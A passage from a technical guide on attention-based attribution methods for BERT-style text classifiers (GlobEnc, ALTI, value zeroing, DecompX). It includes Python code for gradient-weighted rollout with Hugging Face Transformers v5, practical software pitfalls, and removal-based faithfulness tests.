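By the fullest measure, a token's own vector accounts on average for about 81% of its new vector in BERT-base and 84% in RoBERTa-base. On film-review sentences from SST-2, the average was again about 81% in BERT-base, and it ranged across models from 63% in the two-layer BERT-tiny to 85% in BERT-large. In BERT-base, other positions supplied between 1% and 61% of a token's new vector. For [CLS], their share peaked in one of the last two layers, close to where the classifier uses the [CLS] vector.

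Kobayashi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, the matrices in the attention step shrink a typical vector, to an estimated 0.88 of its length in BERT-base. Second, large weights often go to short vectors. Third, the learned scaling in the normalisation step reduces the attention output further. The first cause can't be general, because they estimate that the matrices in RoBERTa-base lengthen a typical vector to 1.30 times its original length, and RoBERTa-base mixes even less.

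The measured residual share can serve as a rough replacement for the assumed half in rollout. With 0.81 in the earlier formula for "not good", the rescaled scores become 0.30 for "not" and 0.70 for "good", instead of 0.40 and 0.60. A more realistic residual share moves rollout back towards raw attention. It also weakens the case that deep rollouts must collapse. If every attention matrix has a Dobrushin coefficient of 0.6, each layer contributes a factor of at most 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.6 = 0.92, and the upper bound after twelve layers is 0.39 instead of 0.07.

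### Completing the layer

The feed-forward step, a second residual connection and a second normalisation come next. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) applies the function *g* again for the second normalisation but leaves out the feed-forward output, because the step's non-linear function cannot be split exactly into parts. That output still has some influence through the standard deviation in *g*. GlobEnc takes the lengths of the resulting parts and multiplies the layers' matrices as rollout does, but adds no identity matrix, because the parts already include the residual connection.

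They fine-tuned BERT-base on three classification tasks and compared the [CLS] row of each variant with the length of each token's gradient × input vector. HateXplain contains social-media posts labelled for hate speech. The cells give mean rank correlations.

| Scores combined by rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, half-share residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
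| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, half-share residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Vector lengths and the actual residual vector each make a large difference. But including more of a layer doesn't necessarily improve a score, and including the first normalisation without the second, as the 2021 analysis did, ruins the result. Modarressi and colleagues traced this to a few dimensions in which the two normalisation steps have extreme learned weights that tend in opposite directions, so the second step seems to undo part of the first.

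Agreement with gradients doesn't prove that GlobEnc is faithful either, but GlobEnc produces a full matrix of contributions between tokens at every layer, which a single gradient pass doesn't. Computing such matrices with gradients for 256 film-review sentences took about two hours, while computing all the attention-based and length-based versions took five seconds in total.

### Distance to the output

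A vector's length also doesn't measure its direction. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors *a* = (3, 1), *b* = (−3, 1) and *c* = (0, 2), which sum to (0, 4). Their lengths are about 3.2, 3.2 and 2.0, so *a* and *b* rank first by length, although most of what they contribute cancels in the sum.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, score each part by how close it lies to the sum. Their method, ALTI, uses the parts $T_i(x_j)$ that remain after the first residual connection and normalisation:

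$$d_{ij} = \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - d_{ik})}$$

Here $y_i$ is the output after normalisation, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's components. In the example, the sum has a size of 4, and the distances from it are 6 for *a*, 6 for *b* and 2 for *c*. Parts at a distance of 4 or more get a score of zero, so *c* gets the whole score. This understates the contributions of *a* and *b*, each of which supplied a quarter of the surviving 4.

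The sum of absolute values is also less affected than ordinary Euclidean length by the few dimensions in which BERT's vectors have very large values. ALTI then combines the layers by rollout.

Ferrando and colleagues removed each method's top-ranked tokens, up to half of the text, and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class, where a larger fall is better.

| Method | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, IMDb | RoBERTa, SST-2 | DistilBERT, SST-2 |
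|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.076 | 0.152 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.161 | 0.240 |
| Integrated gradients, as lengths | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.223 | 0.295 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.269 | 0.332 |

GlobEnc clearly improves on rollout but falls short of integrated gradients in all four columns, despite its high correlation with gradient × input. ALTI comes first in all four. (It also leads on Yelp reviews, where the paper gives its score as 0.255 in one table and 0.221 in another. The next best method scored 0.118.)

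Most of ALTI's gain comes from using distance instead of length. On SST-2 with BERT, replacing length with Euclidean distance to the output raised the score from 0.134 to 0.300, and switching to a distance based on absolute values added only 0.017. The length-based version included only the first normalisation, which *GlobEnc* had shown to work badly, so the jump overstates the benefit of using distance. Including the second normalisation in ALTI made almost no difference.

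ALTI has no class-specific version, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, because it stops at the final [CLS] vector. A part that lies close to this vector could support the predicted class, oppose it, or have no effect on the logits.

### Deleting a value vector

Value zeroing avoids having to split the feed-forward step. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, set one token's value vector to zero in every head of a layer and recompute the rest of that layer. They leave the queries and keys alone, so the attention weights stay as they were. If $\tilde{x}_i$ is the ordinary output for token *i* and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without the value vector of token *j*, the score is

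$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\ \tilde{x}_i\right)$$

The residual connection still carries the token's old vector, even when the token's own value vector is the one set to zero.

In the three-vector example, deleting *a* leaves (−3, 3), which points 45 degrees away from (0, 4), for a score of 0.29. Deleting *b* gives the same score. Deleting *c* leaves (0, 2), which points in the same direction as (0, 4), so *c* scores zero. This reverses ALTI's ranking, but both rankings are valid because the methods measure different things. ALTI divides the existing sum among its vectors, while value zeroing measures how the result would change if one vector were removed. Normalising (0, 2) and (0, 4) gives the same vector, so after that step removing *c* would change nothing.

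Mohebbi and colleagues chose a task with a known answer, in which BERT fills a gap with a word such as "do" or "does" and exactly one marked cue in the sentence determines which is right. Raw attention identified the cue less well than random scores did, and value zeroing identified it better than the other layer-by-layer methods. They also combined the layers by rollout and compared the results with the effect of blanking out each token. In the fine-tuned model, the rank correlation was highest for value zeroing, but still weak at 0.31. It was 0.19 for ALTI, −0.07 for raw attention and −0.09 for GlobEnc.

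These tests cover grammar, not sentiment or topic. Value zeroing with rollout did poorly in removal tests when the *GlobEnc* team tried it on RoBERTa classifiers for SST-2 and MNLI. They say a mismatch in the set-up may have contributed, but they mainly blame the blank-out comparison, which undervalues words that make the same point as other words.

Value zeroing is also slower than the methods based on lengths or distances, because every layer has to run again for each token. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) applies it and the 2020 length-based score to speech models.

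Mohebbi and colleagues make a good objection to the measured residual shares. The vector that a residual connection preserves already contains context from earlier layers, so the 81% share for the position of "good" cannot all be attributed to the word itself.

### From the text to the logit

Rollout handles this accumulated context by multiplying one number per pair of tokens, whatever those numbers measure. A single number can't record that two parts will cancel in a later layer, or that a later layer will ignore one of them. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, keep the whole vectors instead. At every layer, the vector at position *i* is a sum with one part for each input token *k*:

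$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \Leftarrow k}$$

The attention step mixes these parts without merging them. Leaving out biases, the part of its output that belongs to token *k* is

$$z_{i \Leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j A^{(h)}_{ij}\; x_{j \Leftarrow k}\, W^{(h)}_V W^{(h)}_O$$

After layer 1 of the toy classifier, the position of "good" holds separate vectors for [CLS], "not" and "good". In layer 2, the [CLS] position receives all three, and they remain separate.

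DecompX carries the parts through both normalisations with the function *g*. For the non-linear function in the feed-forward step, it divides each unit's output by its input and multiplies every token's part by that ratio. Suppose "good" contributes 3 to a unit's input and "not" contributes −2, for a total of 1. If the unit leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs 0 for negative ones, its output is also 1, so the ratio is 1 and the parts stay at 3 and −2.

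If "not" instead contributes −4, the input is −1, so the unit outputs zero and both parts become zero. Without "not", the unit would have output 3, so the method assigns zero to a word that lowered the output from 3 to zero. BERT's activation function is smoother, but it also comes close to blocking negative inputs. The parts add up to the output in both cases, but this doesn't guarantee that they correctly describe how the words interact.

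The final step treats the classification head in the same way. In the three-vector example, suppose the first component is the logit for the positive class and the second is the logit for the negative class. Then *a* adds 3 to the positive logit, *b* subtracts 3 and *c* contributes nothing, while *a*, *b* and *c* add 1, 1 and 2 to the negative logit. None of the earlier scores for *a*, *b* and *c* could represent these separate contributions to each class. DecompX gives every token a signed score for each class, and the scores for a class add up to its logit.

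For that total to be correct, the method must also divide up the learned biases, which belong to no token. It gives larger shares to parts that are longer and more closely aligned with the bias, in either direction. This rule is a convention, and other ways of dividing the biases would also give the correct total.

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on fine-tuned BERT-base by masking the top-ranked tokens. Each cell shows the average drop in the predicted class's probability.

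| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients, as lengths | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| DecompX without feed-forward steps | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

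DecompX outperforms the other methods by a wide margin on every dataset. Its scores also identify a small set of words that are sufficient for the prediction. When only the top 10% of tokens were left unmasked, accuracy on SST-2 fell by 2.6 points with DecompX, compared with 7.3 for the next best vector-based method and 15.6 for the best gradient-based one.

The classification head contributes most to DecompX's advantage. Without it, DecompX still beats GlobEnc on three datasets but falls behind it on SST-2, so keeping whole vectors doesn't guarantee an improvement. Removing the head also leaves the scores unsigned, because they are then vector lengths. Signs help on this test, since masking a word that opposes the label tends to raise the label's probability. GlobEnc, ALTI and the gradient scores in this comparison are unsigned, so they can rank such a word near the top. A signed version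 of gradient × input would have been a fairer comparison.

There is an even closer rival in relevance propagation. DecompX holds three things at their actual values: the attention weights, the standard deviations in the normalisation steps, and the ratios in the non-linear functions. Once these are fixed, each logit is a linear function of the input vectors plus a constant that comes from the biases:

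$$y_c = \sum_k g_k \cdot x_k + \text{constant}$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient of the logit in this modified network. Without biases, DecompX computes $g_k \cdot x_k$ by carrying the vector of token *k* forward. Gradient × input on the same network gives the same number. This gradient × input calculation is the constant-attention version of relevance propagation, if that version includes the rule for non-linear functions that Arras and colleagues found missing from early implementations.

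DecompX therefore also leaves out the queries and keys, but it takes much more computation than relevance propagation. For a text of 128 tokens, DecompX carries 128 vectors at each of 128 positions, while relevance propagation takes one ordinary backward pass. The backward pass is the better choice for scores on a single class. DecompX is worth the extra computation when someone also wants to know which words make up the vectors inside the network.

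## Computing attention-based explanations in software

Most methods based on attention weights and their gradients take only a few lines of Python on top of a standard classifier. The example below computes Chefer and colleagues' 2021 gradient-weighted method with version 5 of Hugging Face's Transformers library. The simpler methods use only some of the same steps.

### The procedure in code

```python
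import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForSequenceClassification, AutoTokenizer

path = "my-fine-tuned-classifier"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(path)
model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(
    path, attn_implementation="eager", dtype=torch.float32).eval()

# Run one text and request the attention weights
text = "The plot was not good."
enc = tokenizer(text, return_tensors="pt", truncation=True, max_length=512)
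out = model(**enc, output_attentions=True)
assert out.attentions and out.attentions[0] is not None

# Choose a logit and get its gradient for every attention weight
target = out.logits[0].argmax().item()
grads = torch.autograd.grad(out.logits[0, target], out.attentions)

# Combine heads and layers
n = enc["input_ids"].shape[1]
R = torch.eye(n)
for A, G in zip(out.attentions, grads):
    M = (A[0] * G[0]).clamp(min=0).mean(dim=0).detach()
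    R = R + M @ R
scores = R[0]                                  # the [CLS] row

# Drop special tokens and add up word pieces
words = {}
for pos, key in enumerate(zip(enc.sequence_ids(0), enc.word_ids(0))):
    if key[1] is not None:
        words[key] = words.get(key, 0.0) + scores[pos].item()

# Show the original score and the rescaled one
total = sum(words.values())
print(model.config.id2label[target], out.logits.softmax(-1)[0, target].item())
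for (s, w), value in words.items():
    start, end = enc.word_to_chars(0, w, s)
    print(text[start:end], value, value / total)
```

For rollout, the gradients are unnecessary and the loop becomes:

```python
for A in out.attentions:
    M = 0.5 * A[0].mean(dim=0).detach() + 0.5 * torch.eye(n)
    R = M @ R
```

Both loops place each later layer's matrix on the left of the product because the order of multiplication matters. For raw attention, one line replaces the loop: `scores = out.attentions[-1][0].mean(dim=0)[0]`.

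### Choices before the explanation starts

The `.eval()` call switches off dropout, which sets random values to zero during training. With BERT's usual dropout rate of 10%, a model still in training mode zeroes about a tenth of its attention weights and gives a different heat map on every run. `from_pretrained` returns a model in evaluation mode, but a model that has just finished training may still be in training mode. Adding up the values in each row of an attention matrix is a quick check, since they sum to one only without dropout.

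According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes*, the library now loads a model by default in the precision it was saved in, while earlier versions converted everything to 32 bits. A classifier saved in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, stores its weights to only two or three significant digits. That is usually enough to pick a label, but products of small gradients over twelve layers can lose a lot of accuracy to rounding. The example therefore explicitly loads the model in 32 bits.

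Running one text at a time avoids most problems with padding. In a batch, padding tokens receive no attention, but they still attend to the text, and each has a row in the attention matrix. If a text of 20 tokens is padded to 128, 108 of the 128 rows belong to padding, so a score that averages the attention a word receives would mostly measure attention from padding. Hugging Face recommends padding BERT's inputs on the right because the model uses absolute positions. With padding on the left, row 0 would belong to a padding token instead of [CLS].

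BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, including two special tokens, so longer documents are cut off at the end. A 900-token review loses its last 390 tokens. These tokens have no score, which is different from a score of zero, and a display should mark them as cut off. Otherwise a reader may conclude that the model processed the verdict in the final paragraph but gave it little weight.

The usual alternative is to split the document into windows and classify each one separately, which gives each window its own logits. If the software rescales each window's scores to sum to one, a window of plot summary gets as much colour in total as the window that contains the verdict.

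### Which number to explain

The code explains the logit of the predicted class. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a Python library for explaining language models, also uses logits by default, because the softmax makes each class's probability depend on the other classes. With the method in this code, explaining a probability would also weaken the paths through other tokens.

With two logits, it is often better to use their difference, `out.logits[0, 0] - out.logits[0, 1]`, which measures how much the model favors class 0 over class 1. The *Quickstart* for LXT, a library for relevance propagation, suggests something similar for GPT-2. It starts the backward pass with 1 for the chosen output and −1/*N* for each of the others, where *N* is the number of outputs. This removes a constant that the model may have added to every logit, because with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000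 tokens, the starting values add up to almost zero. With two classes, they would add up to 0.5 and leave half of the constant in place, so a binary classifier needs 1 and −1 instead.

The code prints the label's name from the model's own configuration so that users can also check that the index belongs to the intended label. Poché and colleagues describe a practitioner debugging an emotion classifier. The highlighted words look plausible, but some predictions are wrong because two data sources numbered the classes differently. A word-level heat map can't show this kind of mistake.

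### From tokens to coloured words

The method used to combine token scores into word scores can change which word ranks first. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into three pieces with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and "bad" scores 0.35. Adding the pieces gives "unwatchable" 0.6 and puts it first, while the mean (0.2) and the maximum (0.3) both put "bad" first. Adding suits scores that divide up a total, such as relevance, because it preserves the total. The maximum is a poor choice for signed scores. A word whose pieces score 0.3 and −0.5 would get 0.3 and appear to support the class, even though it counts against the class overall.

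The library's word boundaries can also differ from those a reader would expect. BERT's tokenizer treats an apostrophe as a separate word, so `word_ids()` counts "didn't" as three words: "didn", the apostrophe and "t". The score for the negation is then split among them. Splitting the text at spaces first and passing the tokenizer a list of words keeps "didn't" as one word. For a pair of texts, such as a question and an answer, word numbers restart at zero in the second text, so code that groups pieces by word number alone will merge the first word of the question with the first word of the answer. The example avoids this by also recording which text each word came from.

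Rescaling, the last step, can make weak evidence look strong. If three words score 0.40, 0.20 and 0.02 in one review and 0.0040, 0.0020 and 0.0002 in another, dividing by the total or by the largest score gives the two reviews identical heat maps. LXT's examples divide by the largest absolute score, so at least one word always gets the full colour. Using the same colour scale for all texts avoids the problem, provided the method's scores are comparable between texts. Printing the unscaled scores and the predicted probability also helps.

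Rescaling signed scores to between 0 and 1 can also make the colours misleading. Some code subtracts the lowest score and divides by the range, so scores of −0.4, 0 and 0.6 become 0, 0.4 and 1. The word with no effect then gets a medium colour, and the word that counted against the label gets none.

### Why fast attention returns no weights

Obtaining attention weights takes almost no extra computation only if the software already stores them. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that basic attention stores the full matrix in memory, which slows it down, and that optimised versions rearrange the calculation to reduce memory traffic.

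The [CLS] row of "not good" shows how a version such as FlashAttention does without the matrix. Before the division in the softmax, the three tokens have values of roughly 1, 1 and 3. The fast version reads the tokens in blocks and keeps two running totals, one for the weighted value vectors and one for the weights. After [CLS] and "not", the totals are $v_1 + v_2$ and 2. After "good", they are $v_1 + v_2 + 3v_3$ and 5, and dividing the first by the second gives the head's output:

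$$\frac{v_1 + v_2 + 3v_3}{5} = 0.2\,v_1 + 0.2\,v_2 + 0.6\,v_3$$

The weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 never exist in memory. They couldn't have existed when the software read "not", because it didn't yet know that the total would be 5. (Real implementations also subtract the largest score so far, to stop the exponentials from overflowing.)

The Transformers library defaults to SDPA, PyTorch's built-in attention function, which chooses a fast implementation for the hardware. In version 5, requesting attention weights under SDPA produces a warning that recommends `eager`, the library's basic implementation. The SDPA function then returns the head outputs, with `None` in place of the weights. Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs* explains that the library collects attention weights from the second output of each attention module, so it collects no weights under SDPA.

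When BERT gained SDPA support in 2024, the library automatically switched to the basic implementation if a user requested the attention weights, as Hugging Face's *[`BERT`] Add support for sdpa* documents. Code from that time, including tutorial code, may now run without an error until it tries to use the missing attention matrices.

The `assert` line in the example catches this as well as ordinary bugs. An early version 5 release returned `None` for the attention weights of CLIP, a model for images and text. Hugging Face's *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* corrected the bug. The library now has a new minor release every week, so anyone who publishes explanations should record the version number.

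Switching to `eager` keeps the model the same. Hugging Face states that all its attention implementations perform the same computation, so the logits should agree apart from rounding. A service can classify with SDPA, call `model.set_attn_implementation("eager")` for the texts that someone wants explained, and switch back afterwards.

When a web service explains several texts at once, two threads may collect outputs from the same model. In early version 5 releases, these threads could interfere with each other. The Hugging Face developer Cyrilvallez (2026), in *[core] Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, reports that the collected outputs were "fully random" before the fix in February 2026. The developers did not carry the fix back to version 4, and the problem remains for models that use PyTorch's compiler. In a benchmark with the basic implementation, collecting outputs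 added about 2% to the running time, so nearly all the added time from requesting attention weights comes from giving up the fast implementation.

Version 5 also removed head masking, which let researchers switch off single heads. Hugging Face suggests that those who need it stay on version 4. Users can also register a custom attention function, but they must register a matching mask function with it. Otherwise, the library passes no mask and the model attends to padding.

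### Keeping the gradients

PyTorch normally discards the gradients of intermediate results, such as attention weights, during the backward pass. The example uses `torch.autograd.grad`, which returns the gradients for the tensors the user names. Calling `retain_grad()` on each attention tensor before an ordinary backward pass also works. Chefer and colleagues' code attaches a hook to each attention tensor to copy its gradient when PyTorch computes it.

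All three need the record of operations that PyTorch builds during the forward pass. Hugging Face's example for BERT runs the model inside `torch.no_grad()`, which is fine for prediction but stops PyTorch from building that record. The tensors must also be the ones the network used. A matrix recomputed afterwards from the queries and keys has the right values, but the logit wasn't computed from it, so PyTorch has no gradient for it.

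### Memory

BERT-base computes 12 × 12 × 512 × 512 attention weights, or about 37.7 million, for one text of 512 tokens. Each weight takes four bytes at 32-bit precision.

| What the program keeps | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer's [CLS] row, all heads | 6,144 | 25 KB |
| One matrix per layer, averaged over heads | 3.1 million | 12.6 MB |
| All attention weights | 37.7 million | 151 MB |
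| All attention weights and their gradients | 75.5 million | 302 MB |

The attention weights and their gradients take about 300 MB for one text, which is manageable given that the model's own parameters take about 440 MB. For a batch of 32, they take 9.7 GB. An ordinary backward pass would also use another 440 MB to store a gradient for every parameter, which `torch.autograd.grad` avoids.

The memory needed to store attention matrices grows with the square of the text's length, which quickly makes long texts impractical. ModernBERT, a newer encoder, accepts up to 8,192 tokens. Its base version has 22 layers with 12 heads each, so the full set of attention matrices for one text of that length would take about 71 GB.

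A program can avoid this problem by using the identity $\partial y / \partial A_{ij} = g_i \cdot v_j$. It runs the fast implementation, saves one layer's queries, keys and value vectors along with the gradient of each head's output, and then computes only the [CLS] row of weights and gradients. In the last layer of a classifier that reads [CLS], this row is enough because no other row has a gradient. Rollout and the 2021 method still need the other rows in the earlier layers.

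### Adapting the code to other encoders

The code needs almost no changes for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's start token is also at position 0 and feeds the classifier, so `R[0]` is still the right row. RoBERTa puts two separators between paired texts instead of one, and the code drops both. Its vocabulary has different entries for a word with and without a space before it, so it is better to print words from the original text, as the example does, than to print the token names.

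Other classifiers average the final vectors of all tokens instead of using [CLS]. Every token's final vector then contributes to the output, so the attribution is the average of the rows of R. In the rollout of "not good", the [CLS] row gives 0.245 to "not" and 0.375 to "good". The row for "not" gives them 0.640 and 0.255, and the row for "good" gives them 0.415 and 0.480. The averages are 0.43 for "not" and 0.37 for "good", so "not" now ranks above "good", even though the attention weights are the same.

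Last-layer raw attention is particularly poorly suited to these models because each word's vector reaches the classifier directly through the residual connection, which attention weights don't include. Gradient-weighted scores for a single layer also omit this path, but they pick out the relevant rows without any change to the code, as long as one sums over the attending tokens.

DeBERTa, an encoder from Microsoft, computes its attention scores from three terms:

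$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot k^{r}_{ij} + k_j \cdot q^{r}_{ji}}{\sqrt{3d}}$$

The vectors marked *r* represent the distance between the two tokens. The first term compares their contents, and the other two compare one token's content with the distance. The softmax works as usual, so raw attention, rollout and gradient weighting run unchanged. But a large weight may reflect a word's position more than its content, and the final weight doesn't show which contributed more.

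The extra terms matter more for relevance propagation. AttnLRP sends relevance back through the scores, and in DeBERTa some of it goes to the distance vectors, which don't belong to any word. The constant-attention version avoids this problem because it sends nothing through the scores. A few BERT-like models have similar distance terms, which version 5 no longer supports, so those models also need version 4.

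In every third layer of ModernBERT, a token can attend to the whole text. In the other layers, it can attend only to the 64 tokens on either side. The last layer is one of those that cover the whole text, so its [CLS] row can be used as an explanation if the classifier uses [CLS]. The `classifier_pooling` setting shows whether the classifier uses [CLS] or averages the token vectors.

Averaging attention across layers doesn't work because [CLS] is at the start of the text and, in 14 of the 22 layers, can attend only to itself and the next 64 tokens. If every head spread its attention evenly over the tokens available to it in a 512-token text, every word would get 1/512 of the attention from [CLS] in eight layers. In the other 14, a word near the start would get 1/65 and a later word would get zero. The early word would score about 15 times as high only because of its position. Rollout handles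 the zeros correctly because information from a late word can still reach [CLS] through positions in between.

ModernBERT also normalises vectors before each step, not after, so methods that split BERT's layers into parts, such as GlobEnc and DecompX, need new formulas. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of local and global layers by explaining a ModernBERT classifier for Alzheimer's disease at its 22nd and last layer, with six methods that don't use attention weights.

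### Tools that compute attention-based scores

Chefer and colleagues' code for their 2020 method includes its own version of BERT, in which every operation, even simple addition, has a function that passes relevance backward. The `start_layer` setting determines the layer at which the combination begins. For BERT-base, a value of 0 multiplies the matrices of all twelve layers, while 11 uses only the last layer, so the same code can produce quite different heat maps depending on this setting.

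The code also adds the identity matrix and then divides each row by its sum, a step that the published formula leaves out. This can change the scores considerably. In the gradient-weighted version of "not good", "not" scored 0.61 and "good" 0.30, or 2 to 1. Dividing the rows of the same matrices by their sums gives 0.29 and 0.10, or about 3 to 1, because the position of "good" no longer keeps its full score when it passes some on to "not". The code relies on the head-masking functions that version 5 removed, so it probably needs version 4.

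The *explainable-transformers* package on PyPI applies the 2020 method to BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Its text example sets the starting layer to the last one and explains the true class rather than the predicted one, so anyone who copies it will get a last-layer explanation, possibly of a label the model didn't choose. Users also have to specify the path to each layer's dropout module, where the package attaches its hooks. Version 5 passes the dropout rate to the attention function as a number, so those hooks may never run.

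PyHealth implements the 2021 method in a few short functions, but only for models that provide PyHealth's interface. Currently only two of its health-record models do, so explaining a fine-tuned BERT takes extra work. When a visit in a patient's record contains several medical codes, the library gives each code the visit's score, so equal scores within a visit don't mean the codes mattered equally.

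LXT computes AttnLRP by modifying the library's BERT code before the user loads the model. Its BERT example uses a classifier that labels sentences as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. The classifier wrongly labels a sentence containing "they has" as acceptable, but "has" gets a negative score for that label. According to the quickstart, this means the model still treats "has" as an error. That is plausible, but one word's score in one sentence is weak evidence for it. The constant-attention version is the better default for sentiment classifiers, but the guide shows it only for GPT-2.

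A web demo from Amsterdam shows three methods side by side for film-review sentiment: rollout, gradient-weighted rollout with separate positive and negative maps, and integrated gradients at a chosen layer. For integrated gradients, users can choose the "unknown" token or the padding token as the neutral starting point. The demo's developers recommend treating the maps as first hypotheses. The hosted copy has failed with a runtime error, so users may need to run the code locally.

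### Libraries without an attention-based method

Several general libraries for explaining text classifiers have no ready-made method that uses attention weights.

| Library | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Interpreto | LIME, occlusion, Sobol and KernelSHAP, which change the input; integrated gradients and five other gradient methods |
| Captum | Gradients, integrated gradients, relevance propagation, word removal and SHAP variants, some of them also for inner layers |
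| Transformers Interpret | Integrated gradients at the input vectors, through Captum |
| ferret | Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP, with tests for comparing them |

Captum comes closest to computing attention-based explanations, because users can apply its layer methods inside the attention step. The Amsterdam demo uses Captum for integrated gradients. Captum's relevance propagation is generic and lacks the special rules that transformers need for attention and normalisation.

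These libraries are easier to use than most of the attention-based code for someone who wants word scores by any method. Interpreto merges word pieces by default and works with Transformers 4.22 or later. Poché and colleagues say an attribution typically requires 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient computations, which takes seconds. They also warn that similar scores from different methods can mean different things, and advise users to apply several methods and compare them with numerical tests.

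## Testing explanations by removing words

If an attribution identifies the words a classifier relied on, removing those words should change the prediction. A removal test deletes or masks tokens in order of their scores and records how the probability of the predicted class changes. The test requires no human labels, so most papers that propose an attribution method include one.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

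DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two most common measures in 2020 with the ERASER benchmark. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, define them for a text *x* of *L* words, where *f* is the probability of the predicted class:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x_{-l})\big] \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x_{+l})\big]$$

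Here $x_{-l}$ is the text without its *l* highest-ranked words, and $x_{+l}$ contains only those words. A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important words lowers the probability, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should give nearly the original probability.

Suppose a classifier labels "simply not good" as negative, and "simply" has no effect on the probability of that label. The probability is 0.9 with both "not" and "good", 0.7 with only "not", 0.1 with only "good", and 0.5 with neither.

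| Ranking | Probability after removing the top 1, 2, 3 words | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only the top 0, 1, 2 words | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, not, simply | 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.30 |
| not, good, simply | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.15 |
| not, simply, good | 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.20 |
| Average of all six orders | | 0.30 | | 0.30 |

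For the ranking that starts with "not, good", the falls in probability are 0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.40.

Raw attention gave the ranking that starts with "good" in the earlier examples, and that ranking does no better than a random order. The other two match the gradient-weighted scores for the negative logit and for the difference between the logits. The ranking that puts "good" last scores best on comprehensiveness, because "good" points to a positive label once "not" is removed. The ranking that puts "good" second scores best on sufficiency, because "good" next to "not" strengthens the negative label. Since the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present, the best ranking can differ between the two measures even when the classifier's behaviour is fully known.

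Many papers plot the results against the share of tokens removed and report the area under the curve. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly when the most relevant tokens are removed first, and keeps it high for longer when the least relevant are removed first. Sufficiency is measured by keeping only the top tokens, which is the same as removing all the others, so averaging it over every step tests the ranking by removing the least relevant tokens first.

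### Texts with holes

The main objection to these tests is that the shortened texts are unlike anything in the training data. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) make this objection to both ERASER measures in *Evaluating Explanations*. Deleting "not" from "the plot was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence, but deleting "plot" and "good" leaves "the was not", which no reviewer would write. If the probability falls after such a deletion, the missing words may have mattered, or the classifier may not handle fragments sensibly. The problem is worst near the end of the curve, where little text is left.

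Mylonas and colleagues replace words with BERT's "unknown" token instead of deleting them, which keeps the other words in their positions. In their example, the attention from "metric" to "amazing" was 0.07. Deleting "is" raised it to 0.12, while replacing "is" raised it only to 0.08. They avoid the mask token because BERT was pre-trained to predict the word behind it. But BERT's tokenizer rarely produces the unknown token, so a text full of unknown tokens is also unusual.

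Another reply is to use several kinds of removal. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) delete the token, set the attention to it to zero, or insert a mask token, and average the results. Averaging makes it less likely that the outcome is due to one kind of damage, but reporting the three results separately would show whether they agree. One could also train the classifier on texts with missing words, but the test would then apply to a different classifier.

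Removing words in a random order is a useful control because it shows how much the gaps themselves disrupt the classifier. Zhou and Shah tested a RoBERTa classifier on film-review sentences averaging 19 words. Random removal gave a comprehensiveness of 0.218, compared with 0.327 for gradient magnitude and 0.682 for LIME, so gaps alone can't account for LIME's score. The comparison still isn't entirely fair, because LIME fits its linear model to predictions on texts with missing words. Pruthi and colleagues think this is why LIME came first in their own removal tests.

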